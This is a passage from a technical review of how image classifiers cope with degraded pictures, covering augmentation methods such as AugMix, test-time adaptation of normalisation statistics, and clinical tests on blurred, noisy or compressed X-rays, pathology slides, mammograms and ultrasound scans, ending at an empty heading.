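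A linear score w·x with a squared-error loss shows how this changes what the network learns. Averaged over the noise n, and ignoring clipping, the loss is

mean of (w·(x + n) − y)² = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

Training with noise adds a term that penalises the square of the weights. If broad shading differs by 10 brightness levels between two classes and fine texture differs by only 1, the weights on the texture must be ten times as large to change the score by the same amount, so their penalty is 100 times as large. Noise training therefore discourages reliance on weak fine detail. This helps under noise but, as Yin and colleagues found, can reduce accuracy in fog and under low contrast.

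Adding noise during training doesn't always help. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried stability training, which penalises a network when its class probabilities for a noisy picture differ from those for the clean one. They trained a ResNet-50 this way for five epochs, with three noise strengths and three penalty weights. All nine versions had a higher mean corruption error (mCE) than the original network, and even accuracy on unseen types of noise did not improve.

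### Early evidence on transfer

Matched training requires knowing the degradation in advance, so it matters whether training on one type also helps with others. Early results were mostly discouraging. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2017 study by Geirhos and colleagues in which training on specific corruptions did not generalise. They also cite the 2016 blur paper as evidence that training on one kind of blur is not enough for other kinds and that training on several kinds can slightly reduce performance.

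The blur paper itself reports more positive results. Networks trained on complex blur from camera shake became significantly better at recognising pictures with defocus or a moving subject, though the paper describes the transfer as only partial. Results for noise are mixed too. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, training on Gaussian noise greatly improved accuracy under impulse noise but reduced it under motion blur.

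### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried to avoid this dependence on one type of damage by giving the network many different alterations. The method chooses from simple operations such as rotating, shifting and shearing the picture, reducing its number of brightness levels, or inverting its bright pixels. It leaves out noise, blur and other operations that overlap directly with ImageNet-C. For each training picture, the software

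1. builds three chains, each with one to three randomly chosen operations
2. applies each chain to its own copy of the picture
3. averages the three results with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to one
4. mixes this average with the original picture, using a random share m between 0 and 1.

The result is

x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + w₃c₃(x))

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the chains. If a pixel has the value 100, the chains turn it into 200, 50 and 100, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 135. With m = 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 135 = 121. Mixing in the original keeps the picture recognisable even when a chain distorts it badly.

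The software makes two such versions of each picture, and a consistency loss encourages the network to give all three pictures similar class probabilities:

loss = −log p(y) + λ · ⅓ · [KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)]

Here p, p₁ and p₂ are the class probabilities for the original and the two altered versions, M is their average, and λ sets the strength of the consistency term. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖M) = Σ p·log(p/M), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the probability of "cat" in a two-class problem is 0.9 for the original and 0.6 and 0.3 for the altered versions, the expression after λ is about 0.14, compared with zero if all three are 0.9.

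An experiment on CIFAR-10-C measured how much each of these steps contributed. An ordinary Wide ResNet had an error of 26.9%. Training on a single random chain reduced it to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 14.7%. Mixing several chains without the consistency loss gave 13.1%, and the complete method gave 11.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from variety in the training pictures.

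Hendrycks and colleagues used ImageNet-C to compare AugMix with a method that adds uniform noise to random patches of each training image. The table gives ResNet-50's corruption errors.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise patches | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 79 | 67 | 65 |
| Motion blur | 84 | 81 | 66 |
| Fog | 75 | 75 | 67 |
| Low contrast | 79 | 77 | 58 |
| JPEG | 80 | 71 | 69 |
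| All 15 types (mCE) | 80.6 | 74.3 | 68.4 |

The noise patches did not improve performance on fog, while AugMix improved it on all five types and reduced the clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. AugMix also made the networks' confidence more reliable, lowering the average calibration error across four networks on CIFAR-10-C from 23.0% to 8.5%.

The size of AugMix's gain on ImageNet-C depends on the comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues report a 12-point reduction in mCE, but their ordinary ResNet-50 starts at 80.6, compared with 76.7 in the original ImageNet-C paper. In a 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues, AugMix lowered mCE by only 3.9 points, from 76.7 to 72.8. Differences in training length and settings may account for part of the gap between the two reductions.

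### Similarity between training and test damage

AugMix's two largest gains are for low contrast and motion blur, and its operations can produce similar effects. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces an effect like motion blur, and some of the operations change the distribution of brightness. Mintun and colleagues tested whether such resemblance explains the benefits of augmentation in general.

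They compared alterations by the average shift each one causes in a network's last hidden layer, as they had when building ImageNet-C-bar. This time they measured the distance from a corruption's shift to the closest of 100,000 random examples of an augmentation, so that an augmentation could count as similar even if it rarely produces images resembling the corruption.

Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine simple image operations and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between the error and the distance from the training pictures to the corrupted ones was above 0.6, so closer augmentations generally gave lower errors. Including sideways shifts brought the training pictures closer to motion blur, and including an operation that inverts bright pixels brought them closer to impulse noise. The distance measure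 worked poorly for changes in brightness, perhaps because pictures already vary so much in brightness.

Even a small share of corrupted training pictures helped. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error under impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures had that noise. Similarly, Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found that a share of 5% to 10% is enough. This explains how a varied augmentation can protect against several corruptions at once, and why some augmentation methods lost part of their advantage on the dissimilar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar.

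Similarity between the training augmentations and the test corruptions doesn't fully explain gains in robustness. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, added single waves, like those in Fourier heat maps, to AugMix's operations. The error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 10.9% to 9.9%. Adding changes in brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness instead left it at 10.9%, even though these overlap with the test corruptions. The waves gave much stronger protection against waves themselves. At one test strength, the most harmful wave caused an 83% error with ordinary AugMix and 15% with the version with added waves.

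### Correcting the picture first

A simpler idea is to correct the picture before classifying it. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE), which divides the picture into small regions and spreads out the brightness values in each, with a limit to avoid amplifying slight noise too much. After five more epochs of training on pictures processed this way, ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5 and its clean error from 23.87% to 23.55%. The gain is plausible because a low-contrast picture still contains most of its information, and equalisation makes the differences in brightness larger again.

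Denoising made performance worse, raising mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 82.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich used non-local means, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels whose surroundings look similar. They set its strength from an estimate of the noise, so pictures without noise should have stayed almost unchanged. They suspect that it still removed subtle detail from those pictures, and that the resulting slight blur outweighed any benefit for noisy ones.

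The comparison is not quite equal, because the paper describes further training for the equalised pictures but not for the denoised ones. A network trained on denoised pictures might have learned to classify them without the missing detail. The result also concerns a single older algorithm, so it is weak evidence against modern restoration networks. Still, it shows that removing noise from pictures can reduce a classifier's accuracy.

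### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained classifier using the unlabelled pictures it meets in use. One simple form changes only the statistics in batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks that puts each filter's responses on a common scale:

z′ = γ · (z − μ)/s + β

where z is a response, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's responses, and γ and β are numbers learned in training. In normal use, μ and s come from the training pictures.

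Suppose an edge filter has a mean response of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on sharp pictures, and blur halves both. If the filter's response to a blurred edge is 9, normalizing with the old statistics gives (9 − 10)/4 = −0.25, so later layers receive a slightly below-average value for a clear edge. Normalizing with the new statistics gives (9 − 5)/2 = 2, so the value is again well above average.

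Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, combined the old and new statistics:

μ̄ = [N/(N + n)]·μₛ + [n/(N + n)]·μₜ

s̄² = [N/(N + n)]·sₛ² + [n/(N + n)]·sₜ²

Here μₛ and sₛ² are the mean and variance from training, μₜ and sₜ² are those from n test pictures, and N sets how much weight the training statistics get. A large N keeps the network close to its original state, and N = 0 uses only the test statistics. In the edge example, N = 16 and n = 8 give a mean of 8.3.

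The method needs no labels and changes no weights. The table shows mCE on ImageNet-C before and after adaptation, with each corruption and severity processed separately. Results in the last column use at least 4,096 pictures. DeepAugment augments data by altering pictures inside another neural network.

| Network and training | No adaptation | 8 pictures | Thousands of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
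| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized ImageNet | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 40.7 | 38.0 |

Recomputing the statistics raised the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted pictures from 39.2% to 50.7%. The network gets about 76% of clean pictures right, so this recovered nearly a third of the lost accuracy. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the features the network relies on are often still present in the corrupted pictures. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also found that adapting the statistics significantly improves robustness.

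Changes in these statistics can also indicate lower accuracy. Schneider and colleagues combined the shifts in mean and standard deviation into one distance, which was closely related to the error. Within one corruption type, a straight-line fit predicted accuracy to within 1 to 2 points on average. Predictions from one corruption to others in the same group were off by 5 to 15 points on average, too much for a reliable estimate.

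### Entropy minimisation

*Tent* (2020) goes further and adjusts the network to make its answers more confident. It measures uncertainty with entropy:

H = −Σₖ pₖ · log pₖ

The entropy is about 0.52 for class probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, 1.10 when three classes are equally likely, and 0 when one class has all the probability. Tent calculates the average entropy over a batch of test pictures, then changes only γ and β in the batch-normalisation layers to lower it.

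Minimizing entropy works best when the network already leans towards the right answers. Lower entropy doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, because a network that labels every picture "cat" with complete confidence has an entropy of zero. Later results suggest that Tent's updates need special limits, although the Tent paper argues that its objective needs none. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports that adapting on very uncertain pictures can reduce performance, and that errors can build up as a network keeps learning from its own answers.

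Two later methods try to prevent this. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), EATA updates the network only on pictures whose entropy is below a threshold, and SAR looks for settings at which small changes to the network barely affect the entropy. EATA's filter can still let through pictures that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

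### When adaptation fails

Small batches give unreliable statistics. When Schneider and colleagues ignored the training statistics, ResNet-50 needed about eight pictures to do better than it did without adaptation, and the improvement levelled off after 16 to 32. When they combined the training statistics with those of the new pictures, using N = 16, even one picture lowered mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. One picture can help because each filter responds at many positions in it, which gives many values to average.

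The method can also fail when class proportions change. Suppose a filter responds with 12 to cats and 4 to everything else, and 10% of the training pictures show cats. The training mean is 4.8, so the response to cats is well above average. If a camera sends a batch that contains only cats, the recomputed mean is 12, and subtracting it removes the difference that identified them. The formula corrects for a change in the classes as if it were a change in image quality. Keeping some weight on the training statistics reduces the problem. With N = 16 and n = 8, the mean is 7.2, and the response to cats stays above it.

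Adaptation helps less when a batch mixes degradations, because one set of statistics has to fit them all. If blur lowers a filter's mean response from 10 to 5 and noise raises it to 15, a batch with equal shares of both still averages 10, so recomputing the mean changes nothing. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, adaptation reduced ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Two versions of the network without batch normalisation had lower errors, of 57.3% and 56.8%.

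Adaptation may do little for networks trained on much more data. It lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. For the same design trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, it lowered mCE only from 51.7 to 51.6, and for a larger version it raised mCE from 45.7 to 47.3. The method also doesn't apply directly to standard vision transformers, which normalise each picture separately and store no batch statistics.

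### Robustness that appears early and fades

Recent work suggests that ordinary training can lose robustness that the network had earlier. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, compared a ResNet-18's responses to clean and corrupted pictures throughout training. In the early layers, the responses were most similar near the start of training and gradually diverged. This effect was stronger when the corruption was more severe. In the deeper layers, the similarity did not decline steadily.

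They then froze the early layers at different points in training and retrained the rest of the network. Disturbing the input changed the loss less when the frozen layers came from the start of training. This is stronger evidence than the decline in similarity alone, because it tests the effect of keeping those layers. A possible reason is that networks tend to learn broad structure first and only later rely on fine textures that help on clean pictures but are easily damaged.

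The paper proposes two ways to keep the early robustness. Freezing stops updating the early layers after an initial period. Resetting lets training continue, later returns those layers to a saved early version, and then changes them only slowly. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with freezing and 43.1% with resetting. These gains are smaller than the 11.5 points from recomputing batch-normalisation statistics, but neither method requires a batch of pictures with the same damage.

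Resetting reached 46.5% with an improved training recipe. The paper presents this as a gain of 7.3 points, but the baseline is ordinary training, so part of the gain comes from the recipe.

The same group's other 2026 paper, by Yang and colleagues, indicates how much a training recipe can contribute. Their method, Suppress and Diversify, keeps the filters whose responses change least under corruption and replaces the rest with flipped or rearranged copies of the kept filters. The table shows ResNet-50 results with and without this method. Mixup trains on blends of two pictures and their labels, and the modern recipe combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation.

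| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-C-bar mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Ordinary, with the method | 74.5 | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| AugMix, with the method | 74.9 | 68.1 | 75.4 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Mixup, with the method | 74.9 | 68.1 | 71.1 |
| Modern recipe | 80.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Modern recipe, with the method | 79.5 | 61.5 | 65.0 |

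The method lowers mCE on ImageNet-C by 3.6 to 5 points in every case, but it also lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points. On the less familiar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar, it improves results by at most 1.2 points, and with AugMix the result is slightly worse. The modern recipe alone lowers mCE by 10.2 points on ImageNet-C and 13.3 on ImageNet-C-bar, and it raises clean accuracy by 5 points. For someone choosing a classifier for unknown degradations, better general training is therefore a safer first step than a specialised method with a good score on ImageNet-C.

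## Tests of clinical image classifiers on deliberately degraded images

Disease may show in only a few pixels of a clinical image, so slight damage to the image can hide it. Researchers test classifiers on clinical images with simulated corruptions, as they do with photographs. But they also need to count missed disease and false alarms separately, because a degradation can increase one while reducing the other.

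### Fractures in wrist X-rays

The scaphoid is a small wrist bone, and a fracture in it can be a thin line that is easy to overlook. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a convolutional network for detecting these fractures. They took a network already trained on 9,533 X-rays and trained it further on 5,286 from Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan. A separate program finds the scaphoid and crops the X-ray around it, and the classifier receives the crop at 240 by 240 pixels.

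The classifier was 92.0% accurate on 640 clean test images. Lin and colleagues then made 43 altered versions of the test set. The table shows some of the results, with noise measured on the scale of 0 to 255. The numbers of missed fractures and false alarms are calculated from the published accuracy, precision (the share of flagged images that really show a fracture) and recall (another name for sensitivity).

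| Alteration | PSNR (dB) | Accuracy (%) | Missed fractures (of 295) | False alarms (of 345) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.0 | 26 | 25 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | 42.7 | 84.2 | 27 | 74 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | 37.2 | 76.3 | 27 | 125 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 3 | 34.8 | 72.0 | 47 | 132 |
| Grey noise, σ = 4 | 36.1 | 84.2 | 36 | 65 |
| Grey noise, σ = 6 | 32.6 | 77.3 | 35 | 110 |
| Colour noise, σ = 4 | 36.1 | 88.9 | 35 | 36 |
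| JPEG, strength 50 | 38.7 | 86.9 | 54 | 30 |
| JPEG, strength 70 | 36.7 | 86.1 | 54 | 35 |
| JPEG, strength 90 | 32.6 | 76.6 | 26 | 124 |
| Contrast enhancement, mildest | 27.6 | 88.8 | 50 | 22 |
| Contrast enhancement, strongest | 15.6 | 77.0 | 136 | 11 |

Blur reduced accuracy more than noise or compression with a similar pixel error. At a PSNR of about 37 decibels, accuracy was 76.3% with blur and 86.1% with JPEG compression, although the two sets of images had nearly the same SSIM (0.918 and 0.913). Lin and colleagues fitted straight lines to the results between 35 and 50 decibels and found that blur reduced accuracy by 5% to 12% more than the other changes that did not alter the image's geometry.

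The noise was very weak compared with that used in tests on photographs. The weakest noise Dodge and Karam used had a standard deviation of 10, but grey noise with a standard deviation of 6 lowered the fracture classifier's accuracy to 77.3%. A program that called every wrist in this test set normal would be 54% accurate.

Grey noise adds the same value to all three colour channels, while colour noise adds a different random value to each. Lin and colleagues suggest that colour noise did less harm because the network had trained only on grey images. Averaging may also explain the difference. If a filter gives the three channels equal weight, independent noise in them partly cancels, and its standard deviation falls by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Colour noise of 5 should then act like grey noise of about 2.9, which roughly fits the measured accuracies of 85.5% for colour noise of 5 and 86.9%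 for grey noise of 3.

Lin and colleagues also pooled 18,560 degraded images, sorted them by SSIM into 25 equal groups, and found that accuracy rose almost in a straight line with average image quality. They left out the contrast-enhanced images. Most groups probably mixed several kinds of damage, so the trend hides the difference between blur and JPEG compression and is a poor guide to accuracy on images with one particular kind of damage.

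Low resolution was another serious problem. In an emergency, staff may share a screenshot of an X-ray because they can't easily get the original file. Accuracy was 86.3% with screenshots of 900 by 1,050 pixels and 82.8% with screenshots of 550 by 780 pixels from the same viewing program. It was 78.1% with screenshots 600 pixels wide from a different program, so the software probably matters as well as the resolution. Lin and colleagues recommend zooming in on the scaphoid before taking the screenshot, because the classifier doesn't use the rest of the wrist.

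Moving the crop had less effect on accuracy, which stayed at about 86% when the crop's centre shifted by up to 20% of its length, even though some of these crops cut off part of the bone.

All these results come from one network and one hospital system. The clean images had already lost some detail when the software resized the crops to 240 by 240 pixels, so the tests measure the harm from further damage but not from the resizing.

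### Why fine findings suffer first

Suppose a fracture appears as a dark line one pixel wide and 40 pixels long, 20 brightness levels darker than the bone around it. Gaussian blur spreads the darkness sideways. For σ of 1 or more, the centre of the line keeps roughly this share of its contrast:

0.4 / σ

At σ = 2 the line keeps 20% of its contrast, so it is only 4 levels darker than the bone. A dark area 20 pixels wide would keep almost all its contrast at the centre. Blur can therefore remove a hairline fracture while leaving the outline of the bone easy to recognise.

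PSNR barely registers the loss. Erasing the line completely changes 40 of the crop's 57,600 pixels by 20 levels each:

MSE = 40 × 20² / 57,600 = 0.28

This gives a PSNR of about 54 decibels, higher than the average for any degraded set that Lin and colleagues measured. By this score, an X-ray with its fracture line erased is closer to the original than one with the mildest blur, even though that blur lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points.

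Noise hides the line by randomly changing the brightness of each pixel. At a standard deviation of 4, the noise in each pixel is as large as the contrast left in the blurred line. A classifier can still combine the evidence from all 40 pixels in the line, but a shorter line provides fewer pixels.

Tests on tissue images also suggest that compression affects small structures more than large ones. Chen, Janowczyk and Madabhushi (2020), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning*, compressed microscope images of breast cancer and of lymph nodes. Their networks outlined or located structures instead of classifying the whole image. Measurements of small areas of tissue changed most under compression, while measurements of how cell nuclei were arranged across the image stayed relatively stable above 40 decibels. At intermediate compression, performance fell more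 slowly for outlining cancer in lymph nodes than for outlining single nuclei.

### Prostate tissue slightly out of focus

Pathologists look for cancer in thin slices of stained tissue, which laboratories can scan at high magnification. In *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* (2021), Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues tested a network that classifies small square patches of these scans, each about 0.15 mm wide, as prostate tumour, benign glands or other benign tissue.

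The test used six data sets from four institutions, with 120,000 patches from each, including 50,000 with tumour. It included only patches that the network classified correctly before any damage, so the damage caused every error. However, this excludes patches that the network would have classified correctly only after damage, so the test may slightly overstate the net loss of accuracy.

Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues blurred the patches at 16 levels. Pathologists still found the two mildest levels tolerable, but the network missed 372 of the 50,000 tumour patches (0.7%) at the mildest level and 2,476 (5.0%) at the next. The researchers report blur kernel widths of 1 and 3 pixels for these two levels. A kernel one pixel wide normally leaves an image unchanged, so the stated widths may not describe the blur exactly.

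An expert pathologist examined the patches that the network missed at up to the fourth level of blur. Some contained very little tumour, often a single gland or less, and others showed tumour that closely resembles benign tissue. The evidence for cancer in both groups was weak even before blurring, so a small loss of sharpness was enough to change the network's classification.

A network can miss 5% of tumour patches without missing 5% of cancers. If a slide has 200 tumour patches and the network misses ten, the other 190 still reveal the cancer. The risk of missing a cancer is greatest when a biopsy contains only a trace of tumour, because there are few patches to find and each may be the kind that blur hides.

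The blur mainly caused missed tumours, whereas in the wrist X-rays it mainly caused false alarms. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues consider missed tumours the more dangerous error. A pathologist will normally check tissue that the software flags, but nothing draws attention to a tumour that it labels benign. Because the type of error differs between classifiers, a hospital can't assume that blur will make its own classifier raise false alarms rather than miss disease.

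Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence the answer, give some idea of what goes wrong. In an example from Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues, the network still relied on roughly the same regions of a tumour patch after blur had changed its answer to benign. This suggests that it was still using the relevant regions but no longer detected enough evidence of tumour in them.

In *Network Visualization and Pyramidal Feature Comparison for Ablative Treatability Classification*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2021) tested a network that classifies photographs of the cervix by whether the patient is suitable for a treatment that destroys precancerous tissue. Blurring the test photographs at three levels lowered the network's performance and moved its heat maps, which show the areas that influenced the classification, away from the relevant parts of the cervix. The test used only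 photographs that experts considered clear cases, so it doesn't show how blur affects borderline ones.

### Damage specific to one type of imaging

Several corruptions in ImageNet-C, such as snow and frost, have no counterpart in a pathology laboratory. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues simulated common problems with slides. They copied threads, dust spots, oil drops from fingerprints and stray surface cells from real slides and laid them over the image patches. They also stretched the tissue digitally and imitated nine styles of staining.

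They scored the results with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score started at 1 because the network had classified every patch correctly. It fell to 0.92 with a thread across the patch and to between 0.96 and 0.98 with stretched tissue. Poor staining also lowered it substantially. Rotation isn't damage, since tissue on a slide has no correct way up, but rotating a patch still changed some of the network's answers. The F1 score stayed above 0.976 under rotation.

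The heat maps suggest that threads and dust mostly hide evidence, while stretching and changes in stain alter which features the network uses. Stretching also produced the most false alarms. Cleaning the slide can remove dust, but it can't correct the stain or a distortion from cutting the tissue.

One of the six data sets came from the network's training images, and the network was more robust to every kind of damage on that set than on the other five. Testing a classifier on its training images would therefore make it look more robust than it is.

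### How far hospitals can compress images

A single scanned prostate biopsy can take up more than 5 gigabytes, according to Chen and colleagues, and a typical case has about 12 slides. Compression makes the scans easier to store and send, and light compression does little harm in most tests.

For the prostate network, Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues started from a JPEG quality of 80 because many scanners use that setting. Performance began to fall slightly at 75, but the F1 score stayed above 0.95 down to a quality of 15, then dropped suddenly. They still advise against going below 80, which is cautious but makes sense for a diagnostic tool because even a small loss of performance adds up over many patients.

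Chen and colleagues report that JPEG 2000 could shrink files to about 5% of their original size with little effect on their networks' performance. It preserved performance better than ordinary JPEG at the same file size. They also asked pathologists how much compression was acceptable. The limits were 30 decibels for outlining nuclei and for finding immune cells called lymphocytes, and 22 decibels for outlining cancer in lymph nodes. These limits were close to the points where the networks began to fail. However, only one pathologist judged each task, and the answers reflect comfort with the images rather than diagnostic accuracy.

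Lin and colleagues describe their wrist X-ray network as surprisingly resilient to JPEG compression, but their table of results shows lower accuracy than their text. They state that accuracy stayed above 81% even at the heaviest setting, where the table shows 76.6%. They also state that a file can shrink by up to 70% while accuracy stays at 90%, but the table shows 86.1% at a compression strength of 70. That strength is a software setting and doesn't necessarily make the file 70% smaller.

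Missed fractures had already doubled, from 26 on clean images to 54 at JPEG compression strengths of 50 and 70. At 90, missed fractures fell back to 26, but there were 124 false alarms. JPEG compression therefore reduced accuracy less than blur did, but at moderate strengths it reduced sensitivity more.

Jo, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of image compression on deep learning-based mammogram classification*, tested far heavier compression on 9,111 mammograms from the National Cancer Center in South Korea. They trained a small convolutional network to separate malignant cases from normal and benign ones. The table shows the AUC for networks trained on uncompressed images and for networks trained on images with the same compression as the test images. A ratio of 1,000 means the file is one-thousandth of its original size.

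| Compression ratio of test images | AUC, trained uncompressed | AUC, trained at the same ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 5,000 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 11,000 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

At a compression ratio of 10,000, the AUC of the network trained on uncompressed images fell by 0.14. Training on images compressed by the same ratio recovered 0.08, so more than half of the loss came from the difference between training and test images rather than from information destroyed by compression.

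Radiological societies in the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada recommend compression ratios of 15, 20 and 25 for mammograms. The results suggest that these ratios are safe for this network, but its good performance at 5,000 is hard to generalize to other networks. An uncompressed 16-bit image of 3,000 by 4,000 pixels takes up 24 million bytes, and compressing it at a ratio of 5,000 leaves only 4,800. A file that small can't preserve much fine detail, such as the tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer. The network evidently made little use of such detail, but a more accurate one might depend on it and lose more performance when images are compressed.

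Jo and colleagues also tried ResNet-18, a deeper network pretrained on ImageNet, and it did worse. With matching training and test images, its AUC was between 0.80 and 0.84 at ratios up to 5,000 and fell to 0.73 at 10,000. This comparison is inconclusive because a network that is less accurate to begin with may also make little use of fine detail.

The AUC may also understate the decline in practice. About one in five mammograms in the collection showed cancer. With classes this uneven, the area under the precision-recall curve is often more informative, because it falls when false alarms begin to outnumber real cancers among the flagged images. For the network trained on uncompressed images, this area fell from about 0.75 to 0.68 at a compression ratio of 5,000 and to 0.40 at 10,000.

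### How accuracy can hide missed disease

The network was almost as accurate on wrist X-rays with the heaviest JPEG compression (76.6%) as on those with the strongest contrast enhancement (77.0%). However, it missed 136 of 295 fractures with contrast enhancement and 26 with compression, which was no more than on clean images.

The enhancement was CLAHE, a local contrast adjustment that doctors use to make X-rays easier to read and that some imaging software applies automatically. Lin and colleagues suspect that it obscures the contrast along the fracture line. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests on photographs, CLAHE made a network slightly more robust, but that network had trained further on enhanced images. Lin and colleagues recommend CLAHE only for classifiers that have trained on enhanced images.

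Accuracy combines sensitivity and specificity according to how common the disease is:

accuracy = π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · specificity

where π is the share of patients with the disease. In the wrist test set π was 46%, which is high. The strongest CLAHE setting lowered sensitivity from 91.2% to 53.9% but raised specificity from 92.8% to 96.8%.

Suppose the same classifier examines patients of whom only 1% have a fracture, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Its accuracy on clean images is

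0.01 × 91.2 + 0.99 × 92.8 = 92.8%

With CLAHE it is

0.01 × 53.9 + 0.99 × 96.8 = 96.4%

Accuracy rises by almost 4 points, while the share of fractures missed rises from 9% to 46%. Both increase whenever fewer than about 10% of the patients have a fracture. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would conclude that the enhancement had helped.

Part of the drop in performance may come from a shift in the scores rather than a loss of the ability to tell fractures from healthy bone. Lin and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5, so if CLAHE lowers all scores by a similar amount, a lower threshold would recover many of the missed fractures. A complete test needs both AUC, which would help to separate these two explanations, and sensitivity at a fixed threshold. Lin and colleagues don't report AUC. Jo and colleagues report it but not sensitivity at a fixed threshold, so their results don't show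 whether compression would cause a clinic to miss more cancers at the threshold it already uses.

### Training on noisy ultrasound images

An ultrasound scanner builds a picture from echoes. Echoes from tiny structures in the tissue interfere with one another and produce a grain called speckle. A common simulation multiplies each pixel by a random factor:

x′ = x · (1 + n), with n ~ N(0, σ²)

Under speckle noise, bright tissue varies more than dark tissue. Onjun, Sritarapipat and Kaennakham (2026) point out in *Wavelet-Enhanced CNN for Breast Ultrasound Classification Under Speckle Noise* that speckle makes a lesion's margin and the tissue's texture harder to judge. A classifier may need both to recognise cancer.

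In *A Noise-Aware Robustness Evaluation Framework for Breast Cancer Classification in Ultrasound Imaging*, Arriz-Jorquiera, Bakht and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on noisy images helps. They used 780 publicly available breast scans from 600 women, with each scan labelled normal, benign or malignant. They applied Gaussian, Poisson and speckle noise at three levels and compared a small network of their own with Inception V3, a larger pretrained network.

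On clean images, Inception V3 was about 91% accurate and detected 83% of malignant cases, while the small network was 72% accurate and detected 49% of them. At the highest noise level, the small network's accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points under Gaussian noise, and Inception V3's fell by about 32 under Poisson noise. Speckle had less effect on accuracy, but severe speckle reduced the share of malignant cases detected.

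As the noise increased, Inception V3 labelled more malignant lesions benign. The small network sometimes detected more malignant lesions under severe noise than on clean images, but only because it also labelled more benign lesions malignant. Higher sensitivity on degraded images is therefore not necessarily an improvement.

Training on images with the same type and level of noise as the test images raised accuracy in several conditions. The largest gain was for the small network under severe Gaussian noise, from about 46% to 72%. But both networks recognised fewer malignant cases in that condition after this training.

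Training on noisy images can raise a classifier's accuracy on such images while making it miss more cancers. Suppose 100 of 300 lesions are malignant, and a network trained on clean images labels most lesions malignant when the images are noisy. It correctly identifies 80 of the malignant lesions and 60 of the 200 benign ones, so its accuracy is 140/300, or 47%. After training on noise, it correctly identifies 60 malignant lesions and 156 benign ones. Its accuracy rises to 216/300, or 72%, but it misses 40 cancers instead of 20. The second network may still be better, because it separates the two groups better and a lower threshold could restore its sensitivity, but anyone who adopts it unchanged because of its higher accuracy will miss more cancers.

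The reported accuracy figures may be too high. Besides the scans, the collection contains masks, which are outlines of the lesions drawn for other purposes. Arriz-Jorquiera and colleagues gave the networks scans and masks as separate samples and did not keep each scan with its mask when they divided the data. A network could therefore train on the outline of a lesion that later appeared in the test. A mask may also reveal that a scan is normal, because a normal scan has no lesion to outline. Neither problem obviously explains why noise training lowered the detection of malignant cases.

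Jo and colleagues trained networks on a range of compression levels instead of a single one, mixing uncompressed mammograms with mammograms compressed at ratios up to 11,000. These networks did better on the most heavily compressed images than networks trained only on uncompressed ones. The mixture needs to include realistic damage and exclude extremes that no clinic would use. A network trained only at a ratio of 10,000 had an AUC of 0.82 on uncompressed mammograms, compared with 0.87 for networks trained on lightly compressed ones.

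### Accidental damage and deliberate attacks

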